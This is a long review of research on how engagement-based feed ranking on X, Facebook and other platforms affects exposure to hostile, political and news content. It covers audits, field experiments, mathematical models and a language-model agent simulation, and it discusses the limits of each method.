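A test that halves the weight of replies for 1% of users misses any effect on what people write, because creators have little reason to adapt to such a small trial. Economists would say it misses the new equilibrium, the state a system settles into once everyone has adjusted.

Readers influence each other too. If people in the test group share fewer posts, their friends in the comparison group also see fewer, which makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. A company can reduce this problem by changing the feed for whole clusters of connected people. Piccardi and colleagues note that their browser extension cannot do this. Before-and-after studies capture everyone's response but lack a clear comparison.

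### A model that separates exposure from engagement

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, October 2026) offers a way to estimate the effects of ranking changes that nobody has tried. The researchers fitted a model to retweets of Italian news outlets and politicians on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. After they removed accounts that were not active every month, each month's data covered 75 to 90 outlets and politicians and about 7,400 to 9,400 users.

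The model divides a user's retweets of an account into what the user saw and how the user responded:

expected retweets = posts viewed × share of views that go to the account × chance of retweeting a viewed post

If someone views 200 posts in a month, a tenth of them from one newspaper, and retweets one in five of the newspaper's posts, they are expected to retweet it four times. Six parameters control the calculation. Two set how many posts a user views, given how much they retweeted the month before. Three set the exposure: how much the feed relies on people with similar tastes, how strongly it favours those people's favourite accounts, and how much it rewards frequent posting. The last sets how closely the chance of a retweet follows past behaviour. To simulate a new ranking, the researchers change the exposure parameters and keep the users' responses the same.

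In the chronological feed, each user saw only accounts that they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, though they rose in about a third of the months. Users spread their retweets more evenly, by the equivalent of about one extra account, and the audiences of different accounts became less separate. Halving the parameters for similar tastes and frequent posting raised retweets by 3.8 per user, but the gains on the other two measures were only about a tenth as large as with the chronological feed.

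In 54 of 55 months, the model reproduced the month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. The correlation between real and simulated values was 0.86 for retweets per user, 0.85 for how widely users spread their retweets, and 0.61 for the separation of audiences. These checks were easier to pass because the team fitted the parameters to the same months and started each simulation from the previous month's real data.

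A harder problem is that the data don't record what each user saw. A user who never retweets a newspaper may dislike it or may never see it, and only the model's assumed formulas separate the two cases. Field experiments in the United States support the prediction that engagement falls under a chronological feed, although on X the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. No experiment has tested the predictions about how users spread their attention or how separated audiences are.

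Pisani and colleagues can estimate what happens when a change reaches 10% of users or all of them, but this only partly addresses the equilibrium problem, because their model holds fixed what the leading accounts post and lets users lose interest in accounts but never take up new ones. Leaving out new accounts matters because, in an experiment on X, people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

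### Language models as users

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (November 2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues replaced users with agents run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Unlike the accounts on X described earlier, these agents did not use a live platform. The team gave each agent an age, a gender and a level of education, and kept the 13,835 that took any action. They randomly assigned the agents to five versions of the feed. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received a feed of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

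| Feed | Actions on news posts per round |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added at random places | 0.23 |
| Two news posts added under a celebrity's name | 0.35 |
| Four news posts added at random places | 0.36 |
| Two news posts added in first and third place | 1.62 |

Position appears to matter far more than quantity, but this result depends on how steeply the agents' interest fell as they moved down the feed. In the unchanged version, they engaged with 85% of the posts at the top and only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. The first three posts received 70% of all actions.

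People also favour the top of a feed, though much less than the agents do. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users the same sets of ten posts in different orders and asked which they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of being chosen by about 40%. For the agents, the odds were more than 99% lower at eleventh place or below than at the top. The comparison is rough, because the Reddit users had only ten posts to look at, and people scrolling through a real feed may stop before the eleventh. The agents don't scroll, because the language model receives all 40 posts as one block of text. Such models often use some parts of a long text more than others, so Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect.

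Li and colleagues compared only the added-news results with human behaviour, using an earlier field experiment in which researchers nudged YouTube into recommending more news. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, the share of news in what people watched rose by 1.36 points. The simulated agents' share of actions on news rose by 1.33 points per percentage point when two posts were added and by 1.11 when four were added. These figures are close to the human one, but even users who picked posts at random would show a rise of 1 point, because news would make up the same share of their choices as of their feeds. The match is therefore weak evidence that the agents judge posts as people do, and no evidence that they respond to ranking as people do. As a better test, Li and colleagues suggest recording the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people.

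### The methods compared

| Method | What varies | What researchers record | What it can show | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code and leaked documents | Nothing | Formulas, weights, internal reasoning | What the company rewards | Weights alone don't reveal exposure |
| Automated test accounts | One action, setting or profile detail | Posts served to each account | Whether the feed responds to that detail | Artificial behaviour, noise, bans |
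| Donated data | Nothing | Real feeds and reactions | What volunteers actually see | Self-selected users, no alternative feed |
| Ranked and chronological feeds of the same person | The whole ranking system | Posts in both feeds | How ranking changes that person's exposure | The baseline favours frequent posters, and the weights are not isolated |
| Browser extension | The order of posts already delivered | Exposure, behaviour, survey answers | How order affects real people | Desktop only, limited to posts the platform chose |
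| Experiment with the platform | Whatever the company allows | Exposure, behaviour, survey answers | The effect of a change on the users who get it | Misses creators' responses, and often tests the whole system at once |
| Before-and-after study | A change for everyone | Mostly public posts and reactions | The combined response of users and creators | Other events can cause the same pattern |
| Simulation | Any part, including single weights | Simulated exposure and engagement | Possible effects of untested changes | Results depend on assumptions about people |

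## Does engagement ranking show people more hostile and divisive posts?

Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more hostile and divisive posts in early 2023. Smitha Milli, a co-author of the theory of weights discussed earlier, and five colleagues measured this effect in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 people, they compared the tweets at the top of the ranked feed with the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

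### Two feeds for the same person

Milli's team recruited participants over two weeks in February 2023 through a website that pays people for small tasks. All of them lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, covering the page so the person couldn't read them. At the same time, the team requested the first ten tweets from the person's chronological feed. Each participant then rated the tweets from both of their feeds, about twenty in all, in random order.

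They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was, and said how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it left them feeling better or worse about each side. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed.

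| Rating | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
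| Author's hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |

Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Ratings by the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern, so the difference probably isn't due to readers misjudging their opponents' tone.

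Milli's team expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, sad and anxious, but people reported more of all four emotions. A feed tuned to bring people back can evidently also make them angrier.

Tweets from the reader's political opponents made up a larger share of the political tweets in the ranked feed (16%) than in the chronological feed (11%). The share from the reader's own side was nearly the same, at 50% in the ranked feed and 48% in the chronological one.

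Like other comparisons with a chronological feed, this one can't isolate the effect of the weights. It may also understate ranking's overall effect, because past ranking had already influenced whom the participants followed and what others posted. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

X has since replaced this ranker with the transformer described earlier and changed the weights. The audit is therefore evidence about Twitter in February 2023, and the differences on X today could be larger or smaller.

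### What the readers wanted

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so their revealed preference was for that feed. To measure stated preferences, Milli's team asked participants about each tweet they had rated and whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants favoured the ranked tweets overall by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they favoured the chronological feed by 0.18.

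Stanford (2026) reported in August that its scholars had also found a mismatch between X's main feed and users' stated personal values, and that the mismatch grew as the algorithm got better at interpreting their behaviour. The study covered values in general, so it doesn't show whether the new ranker still favours hostile posts.

Milli's team also tried ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's twenty or so tweets. The resulting feed was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

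But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People seem to mind insults much less when the target is someone else. A feed ranked this way might be calmer but still become an echo chamber, where people mostly see views they already hold. Readers' feelings about the two sides also did not differ significantly from their feelings after Twitter's selection.

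It may be possible to reduce hostility without showing people a larger share of tweets from their own side. Only three scores were possible, so many tweets tied, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from people's own side did not rise. There may also have been few civil tweets by opponents to promote, because the ranking had only twenty tweets to choose from and half had already been selected for engagement, whereas a platform could search a far larger pool.

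### Random posts instead of ranked ones

A chronological feed still reflects people's choices about whom to follow. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that removed that influence too. An Indian short-video app with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop, gave 2 million randomly chosen people random posts instead of personalised ones. Another 6 million kept the usual feed, which TipTop had designed to maximise time spent.

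Kalra looked for posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Kalra counted a post as toxic if TipTop classed it as political and Perspective, a Google tool that rates how abusive text is, scored it as toxic.

Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the comparison group, whose members saw 19 on average. But they also spent 35% less time on the app and saw 14% fewer posts overall, 212 instead of 247. Roughly half of the 27% reduction therefore came from people seeing fewer posts. Toxic posts made up about 6.5% of what they saw, compared with about 7.7% for the comparison group.

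The random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw on average, but increased it for those who had watched the fewest before the experiment. Among people who had watched the most, the comparison group saw 38 toxic posts in the month and the random-feed group saw about 19. Among those who had watched the fewest, the comparison group saw 10 and the random-feed group saw 13. TipTop's ranking had been concentrating toxic posts on people who tended to watch them and keeping them away from others.

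Sharing of toxic posts fell by less than viewing. People with the random feed shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but Kalra estimates they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they saw it. The heaviest viewers account for this increase. They saw 49% fewer toxic posts and shared 34% fewer, so they shared about 29% more for each one they saw. Kalra's explanation is that their tastes stayed the same and they looked for the posts the feed no longer supplied. People who had seen few toxic posts before did not start sharing them when the random feed increased their exposure. In a model Kalra fitted to the data, cutting exposure by 1% reduces sharing by only 0.16%.

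A survey of more than 8,000 of these users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was large enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. It also found that the people who cut their use of TipTop most had moved to other apps. If those apps showed them similar posts, their total exposure fell by less than the drop TipTop recorded.

Kalra did not intend the random feed as a product, and no company would adopt one with this drawback. The experiment shows that personalised ranking raised average exposure to hateful posts on an app where people rarely follow each other. The random feed removed personalisation altogether, so the experiment can't show whether different weights would have avoided the increase.

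### How a few strong reactions can move a feed

Hostile posts may rise in a feed simply because they get reactions. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden suggest in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that in a polarised country, attacking the other side may attract more engagement than praising one's own. If a minority reacts much more often than everyone else, a feed can also drift towards extreme posts that most people don't find especially attractive.

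Suppose 60 people click on a balanced article and three of them like it, while 30 click on a fierce one and nine like it. If the ranking counts only clicks, the balanced article leads 60 to 30. If each click adds one point and each like adds ten, the fierce one leads 120 to 90. It moves to the top, where more people see it and some of them click.

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, people want to know some fact, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Their opinions and the positions of news items each follow a bell curve centred on the truth. Before clicking, people can see only which side an item is on, and most prefer their own side. They are also more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, they may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to their own opinion.

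The crucial assumption is that people are more likely to be the kind who highlights the further their opinions are from the middle. In the basic version of the model, the chance is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation away, and 86% at two.

A click adds 1 point to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η points (η is the Greek letter eta). The feed ranks items by popularity, which affects the next person's clicks. After many rounds, clicks settle into this pattern:

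clicks on items with position y ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such items are, and μ(y) is how many highlights they tend to attract. If highlights get no extra weight (η = 0), people click on each kind of item in proportion to its supply. If items are spread as widely as opinions, those one standard deviation from the middle then get 61% as many clicks as those in the middle. Leaving aside people's preference for their own side, μ is about 0.015 in the middle and 0.084 one standard deviation away. With η = 100, the more extreme items then get 2.3 times as many clicks as the middle ones.

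In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the left and the right clicked on grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a company that cares only about engagement would choose a large η.

These effects depend on people with extreme views reacting more. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, a larger η shifts clicks towards the middle, because most people are there. When everyone has a 20% chance of highlighting, items one standard deviation from the middle go from getting 61% as many clicks as those in the middle to 41%. Engagement still rises, while misinformation and polarisation fall. Germano and colleagues think this case fits sport and entertainment, because earlier Facebook data showed that shares clustered at the political extremes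 for hard news but not for softer subjects. If they are right, the same weight on shares could be harmful for posts about elections but not for posts about football.

The model also assumes that the truth lies at the centre of opinion. In the model, "misinformation" means distance from the truth, so anything that promotes extreme items must promote false ones. That conclusion may not hold where the centre of opinion is wrong. An extreme item also need not be hostile, although extremity and hostility often go together in politics.

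### Testing the feedback with people

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, also including Germano and Gómez, tested these assumptions on American volunteers in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). First, 432 people each saw four lists of ten articles, one list each on immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policy. All the articles in a list covered the same event, with two from each of five political positions ranging from far left to far right. Participants clicked on one article per list and said whether they would like or share it.

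People did prefer articles from their own side, and an article at the top was about twice as likely to get a click as one in tenth place. People with strong views also reacted modestly more often. About 50% of people on the far left and 47% on the far right liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. People in the centre react far more than they do in the basic model, which should weaken the effect.

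The team then recruited 1,534 people to use lists whose rankings changed in response to what participants did. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. The others counted a like or share as 100 extra clicks and had separate rankings for the left, the centre and the right. With these separate rankings, people on the left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than with the shared lists, and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Far-right articles had an average position of 3.2 in the right's ranking, compared with 7.7 on the shared lists. People in the centre clicked on much the same articles under both systems.

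The experiment changed the reward for reactions and the personalisation together, so it can't separate their effects. In the team's simulations, which predicted the results with people quite well, personalisation had the larger effect. The reward was also very large. For comparison, in X's August 2026 weights, a like is worth 1.25 clicks and a copied link is worth 50. There were only three independent lists for each subject and system, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as a single observation.

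Both models rank by popularity, as a bestseller list does, which limits how far their results apply to large feeds. X and Facebook predict how each viewer will react, so if the predictions are good, a moderate who never likes fierce articles shouldn't see more of them because partisans like them. Other people's reactions can still affect what the moderate sees, because predictions rely on the behaviour of similar users, especially for new posts and new users, and Facebook's downstream MSI deliberately counted other people's likely reactions.

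Germano and colleagues also looked for the effect in surveys from Italy and the United States, taken before and after Facebook's 2018 change. People who got their political information from the internet, especially Facebook, became more likely than others to report extreme positions and dislike of the other side. This result fits the model, but those groups might have diverged after 2018 for other reasons, and the effect on extreme positions may have taken time to appear.

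### Does seeing hostile posts change how people feel?

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used the browser extension described earlier to test whether seeing more hostile posts changes affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the other party compared with one's own.

The participants were American Democrats and Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. They joined in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. For the first three days, they all saw their normal feeds. The extension then reordered posts for some participants for a week and left the feed unchanged for others.

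A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the changes began.

In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

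| Change in feelings compared with unchanged feeds | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth to the other party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth to the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

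The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of growth in US affective polarisation. The intervals for the day after nearly reach zero, so the true effect could be much smaller than estimated. Still, two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as hypothesised, and three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X.

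Surprisingly, a 23% increase had as large an effect as a 91% cut. The intervals are wide, so chance could explain this. Or people may pay more attention to a post inserted at random among those they were about to read than to the absence of a post they never knew about.

Piccardi and colleagues moved posts according to their content and left X's ranking weights unchanged, so they tested the effect of exposure, not of engagement ranking. In the Twitter audit, hostility was about a fifth more common among political tweets in the ranked feed (46% against 38%), close to the 23% increase on X. If the two measures of hostility are comparable, engagement ranking might lower people's ratings on a feeling thermometer by a degree or two. This is a guess, because the studies defined hostility differently and examined versions of the service a year and a half apart.

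### The case that ranking matters little

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review behavioural research and dispute three common claims: that the typical user sees a lot of false or inflammatory material, that ranking algorithms are mostly to blame for what they do see, and that social media is a main cause of polarisation.

The Twitter audit partly supports them on the role of algorithms. Without ranking, 38% of the political tweets would still have been hostile to the other side, compared with 46% in the ranked feed. People choose to follow hostile accounts. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes Zimmerman and colleagues' research on retweets, which found that people are drawn to relatively extreme members of their own side. The heavy viewers in Kalra's study also kept their tastes when the feed stopped catering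 to those tastes. But these choices don't explain the extra eight percentage points, because the audit by Milli's team compared ranked and unranked feeds for the same person.

On TipTop, the heaviest viewers saw almost four times as many hateful posts as the lightest. When exposure is this uneven, the average is a poor guide to harm. A small average might mean that everyone sees a little hostility or that a few people see a lot, and those people might include the ones most likely to act on it.

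There is stronger evidence that the effects on attitudes are small. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election, switching people to a chronological feed did not detectably change affective polarisation. A longer trial assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Its organisers report in Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, and that the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

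The effect after six months is no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, so it apparently doesn't build up over months. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the six-month figure averages five different rankings. The effect could be larger if a company changed the ranking for everyone and politicians and publishers adapted to it.

Toxic posts seem to have kept some people using TipTop. Those who had watched the most toxic posts cut their use most when the feed stopped supplying them. Germano and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, in which reducing toxic content lowered engagement. These results count against another objection, that a company that cares about daily users will remove hostile posts because they put people off.

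Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and they conclude that a platform would probably lose little. But the share of posts that people liked was 16% lower than in the comparison group when the extension hid hostile posts, and 22% higher when it added them. With a few hundred people in each group, differences of that size can arise by chance. A company that counts a 0.15% rise in sessions as a success would want a much larger test before accepting that hiding hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement.

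They also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. That doesn't rule out hostility helping posts reach the feed, because X had already picked these posts for their predicted engagement, so a dull moderate post would rarely have appeared. Hostility could have helped more of the hostile posts get picked, even if the hostile and moderate posts that were picked performed equally well.

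The six-month trial had the best chance of detecting an effect on how much people used the platforms. Compared with people who kept their normal feeds, those with alternative rankings spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

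## Does engagement ranking change the politics and news people see?

In a 2023 experiment on X, the ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological feed and fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on several current issues. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which didn't need X's cooperation because users could already choose between the two feeds.

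The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the study, 76% of participants had been using X's default ranked feed and 24% had been using the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore run two experiments at once, switching ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed and off for people who had been using the ranked one.

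### What the ranked feed added and removed

A browser extension saved the first 100 posts each volunteer would see in each of the two feeds. The language model Llama 3 then classified about 268,500 posts from each feed by political leaning and type of author. The categories in the table overlap.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
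| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the rise was 20% for conservative posts and 3% for liberal ones. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, partly because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else.

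The loss of news was much larger than the political shift. Liberal and conservative outlets each lost about 56% of their exposure, but liberal outlets started with more exposure, so their share of the feed fell by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for conservative outlets. A ranker that demotes news regardless of its politics can still change the political balance if one side's outlets were more common at the start.

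Some of the loss of news reflects the choice of a chronological feed as the baseline, since that feed favors accounts that post often, as news outlets do. The news that remains may also be better. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit that used a browser extension to keep people on either the chronological or the ranked timeline, found that the ranked timeline had less news but of higher quality.

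### Opinions moved in only one direction

The next table shows how each switch changed people's answers and behaviour, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
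| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| All political attitudes combined, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.02 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

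A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone with median views to a position more conservative than about 55% of people. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21, because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. The change seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

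The experiment that switched ranking off had about three times as many people as the one that switched it on, so a small sample can't explain why it found no clear effect. Its published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the combined measure. If switching ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the result would have been about −0.12, which is outside that interval.

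### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues propose that ranking has a lasting effect through the accounts people follow. For example, someone might see a post by an unfamiliar activist in the ranked feed and follow them. The activist's posts can then appear in the chronological feed too. Switching ranking off stops new suggestions but leaves the list of followed accounts unchanged.

The researchers checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Those who switched also followed more political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the entire increase. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

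The team then compared what the chronological feed would show each group. For people who had just spent seven weeks with ranking, the chronological feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than for people who had stayed without ranking. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from few people. Only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, and the difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. That difference is also smaller than the 5.5-point change in opinion about the Trump investigations, so new followers of conservative accounts couldn't explain the whole change even if they had all changed their minds. People who already followed one conservative account and added others might explain some of the rest. Otherwise, the ranked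 posts themselves must have changed opinions, and those opinions would have to last for some other reason.

Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts from two different groups of people. No participant switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back, which would have tested this directly. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often had a degree, and used X more for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose their own feed setting may differ in ways a survey doesn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see.

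### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known evidence that ranking doesn't affect political attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the ranked one.

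People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which means ranking had reduced both. On Facebook, they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, so ranking had increased it there. On X, by contrast, ranking slightly increased the share of political posts.

These changes in exposure did not detectably change polarisation or other political attitudes. Some of their effects could have offset each other. For example, seeing less abuse might have made people warmer towards their opponents, while seeing more unreliable news made them colder. An experiment that replaces the whole ranking system can't separate these effects.

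A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news, because reshares had been amplifying it, whereas people with the chronological feed saw more political content. Attitudes did not detectably change in either group. A third experiment showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and attitudes again did not detectably change, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

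### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook was changing its ranking while the researchers were studying it. Around the election, it introduced temporary emergency ("break-glass") measures. In November 2020, for instance, it adjusted the feed to improve what it called news ecosystem quality. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of desktop browsing by 1.3 million Americans, which found that this change reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their monthly traffic.

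In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues argued that such changes could have affected the conclusions of the chronological-feed experiment. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) describes this objection and notes that platforms rarely disclose these changes in full, even to researchers they work with.

The objection is strongest for untrustworthy content. Demoting a post lowers its place in a ranked feed but not in one sorted by time. The measures would therefore have reduced untrustworthy content much more in the comparison group's ranked feed than in the chronological one, which would make Facebook's ranking look better at limiting unreliable sources than it normally was.

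Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the ranking Facebook used in those months, but the results may not apply to other periods. If the usual ranking changes attitudes more than the emergency version did, the experiment would have underestimated the effect of removing it. Critics haven't shown that the usual ranking has a larger effect, and a measure introduced in November was in place for only part of the three-month experiment.

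### How both sets of results can be true

The X and Meta studies both removed ranking for people who were used to it, and neither detected a change in political attitudes. Only the X study, by Gauthier and colleagues, also introduced ranking to people who had been without it, which did change their opinions. The Meta result is therefore compatible with ranking having had an earlier effect that a few months without it didn't undo.

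Their results on polarisation are also consistent. On X, neither switch changed partisanship or dislike of the other party. The opinions that did change were about issues in the news that summer, and people may hold such opinions less firmly than their party loyalty.

The X experiment was the shorter one, so the length of the experiments doesn't explain the difference. But seven weeks is brief compared with the years that most participants in either study had already spent with ranked feeds, and neither study can show what happens to someone who joins a platform and uses its ranked feed for a decade.

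The platforms also differ. Facebook's ranker reduced political content, so there was less reason to expect it to move opinions as X's did. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, called the X findings "complementary rather than contradictory" in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). In his view, X's algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content in that setting, and it might favour other politics in another country.

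Gauthier and colleagues see further support in an earlier experiment that paid people in 2018 to leave Facebook altogether. Leaving reduced political polarisation, perhaps because it removed posts from followed accounts as well as recommendations. But it also removed friends' posts, groups and everything else on the site, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of ranking in particular.

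### What the experiments leave open about weights

None of these experiments shows how weighting replies more heavily or shares less heavily would change the politics or news people see. The comparisons with a chronological feed changed the whole ranking system at once. Removing reshared posts from a feed is also different from reducing the weight on resharing, which would rank original posts lower if people were likely to share them but leave reshared posts in the feed.

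X's conservative tilt could have come from any part of its ranking system or from the preferences of its owner, Elon Musk, but it probably began before he bought the company in 2022. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept nearly 2 million active accounts on a chronological feed for comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Twitter's researchers, describes the results. Gauthier and colleagues note that the ranked feed already favoured right-wing content at that time.

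X's ranked feed still amplified right-leaning posts in November 2024, when Morosini and colleagues ran their AI-controlled accounts on the platform. It did so for both left- and right-leaning accounts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer of them than the chronological feed did. These studies used different methods and can't show whether Musk's ownership strengthened the tilt toward right-leaning posts.

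Replies may be part of the reason. The Stanford study of personal values described earlier covered 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values but often replied to posts that didn't. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but they seemed to have an outsized influence on what X showed next, especially for Democrats. Twitter's 2023 formula also weighted a reply far more than a like. A Democrat who argues with conservatives could therefore receive more conservative posts without wanting them. The study was observational, and its co-author Ziv Epstein said that Democrats might also see more of them because X has more right-wing content.

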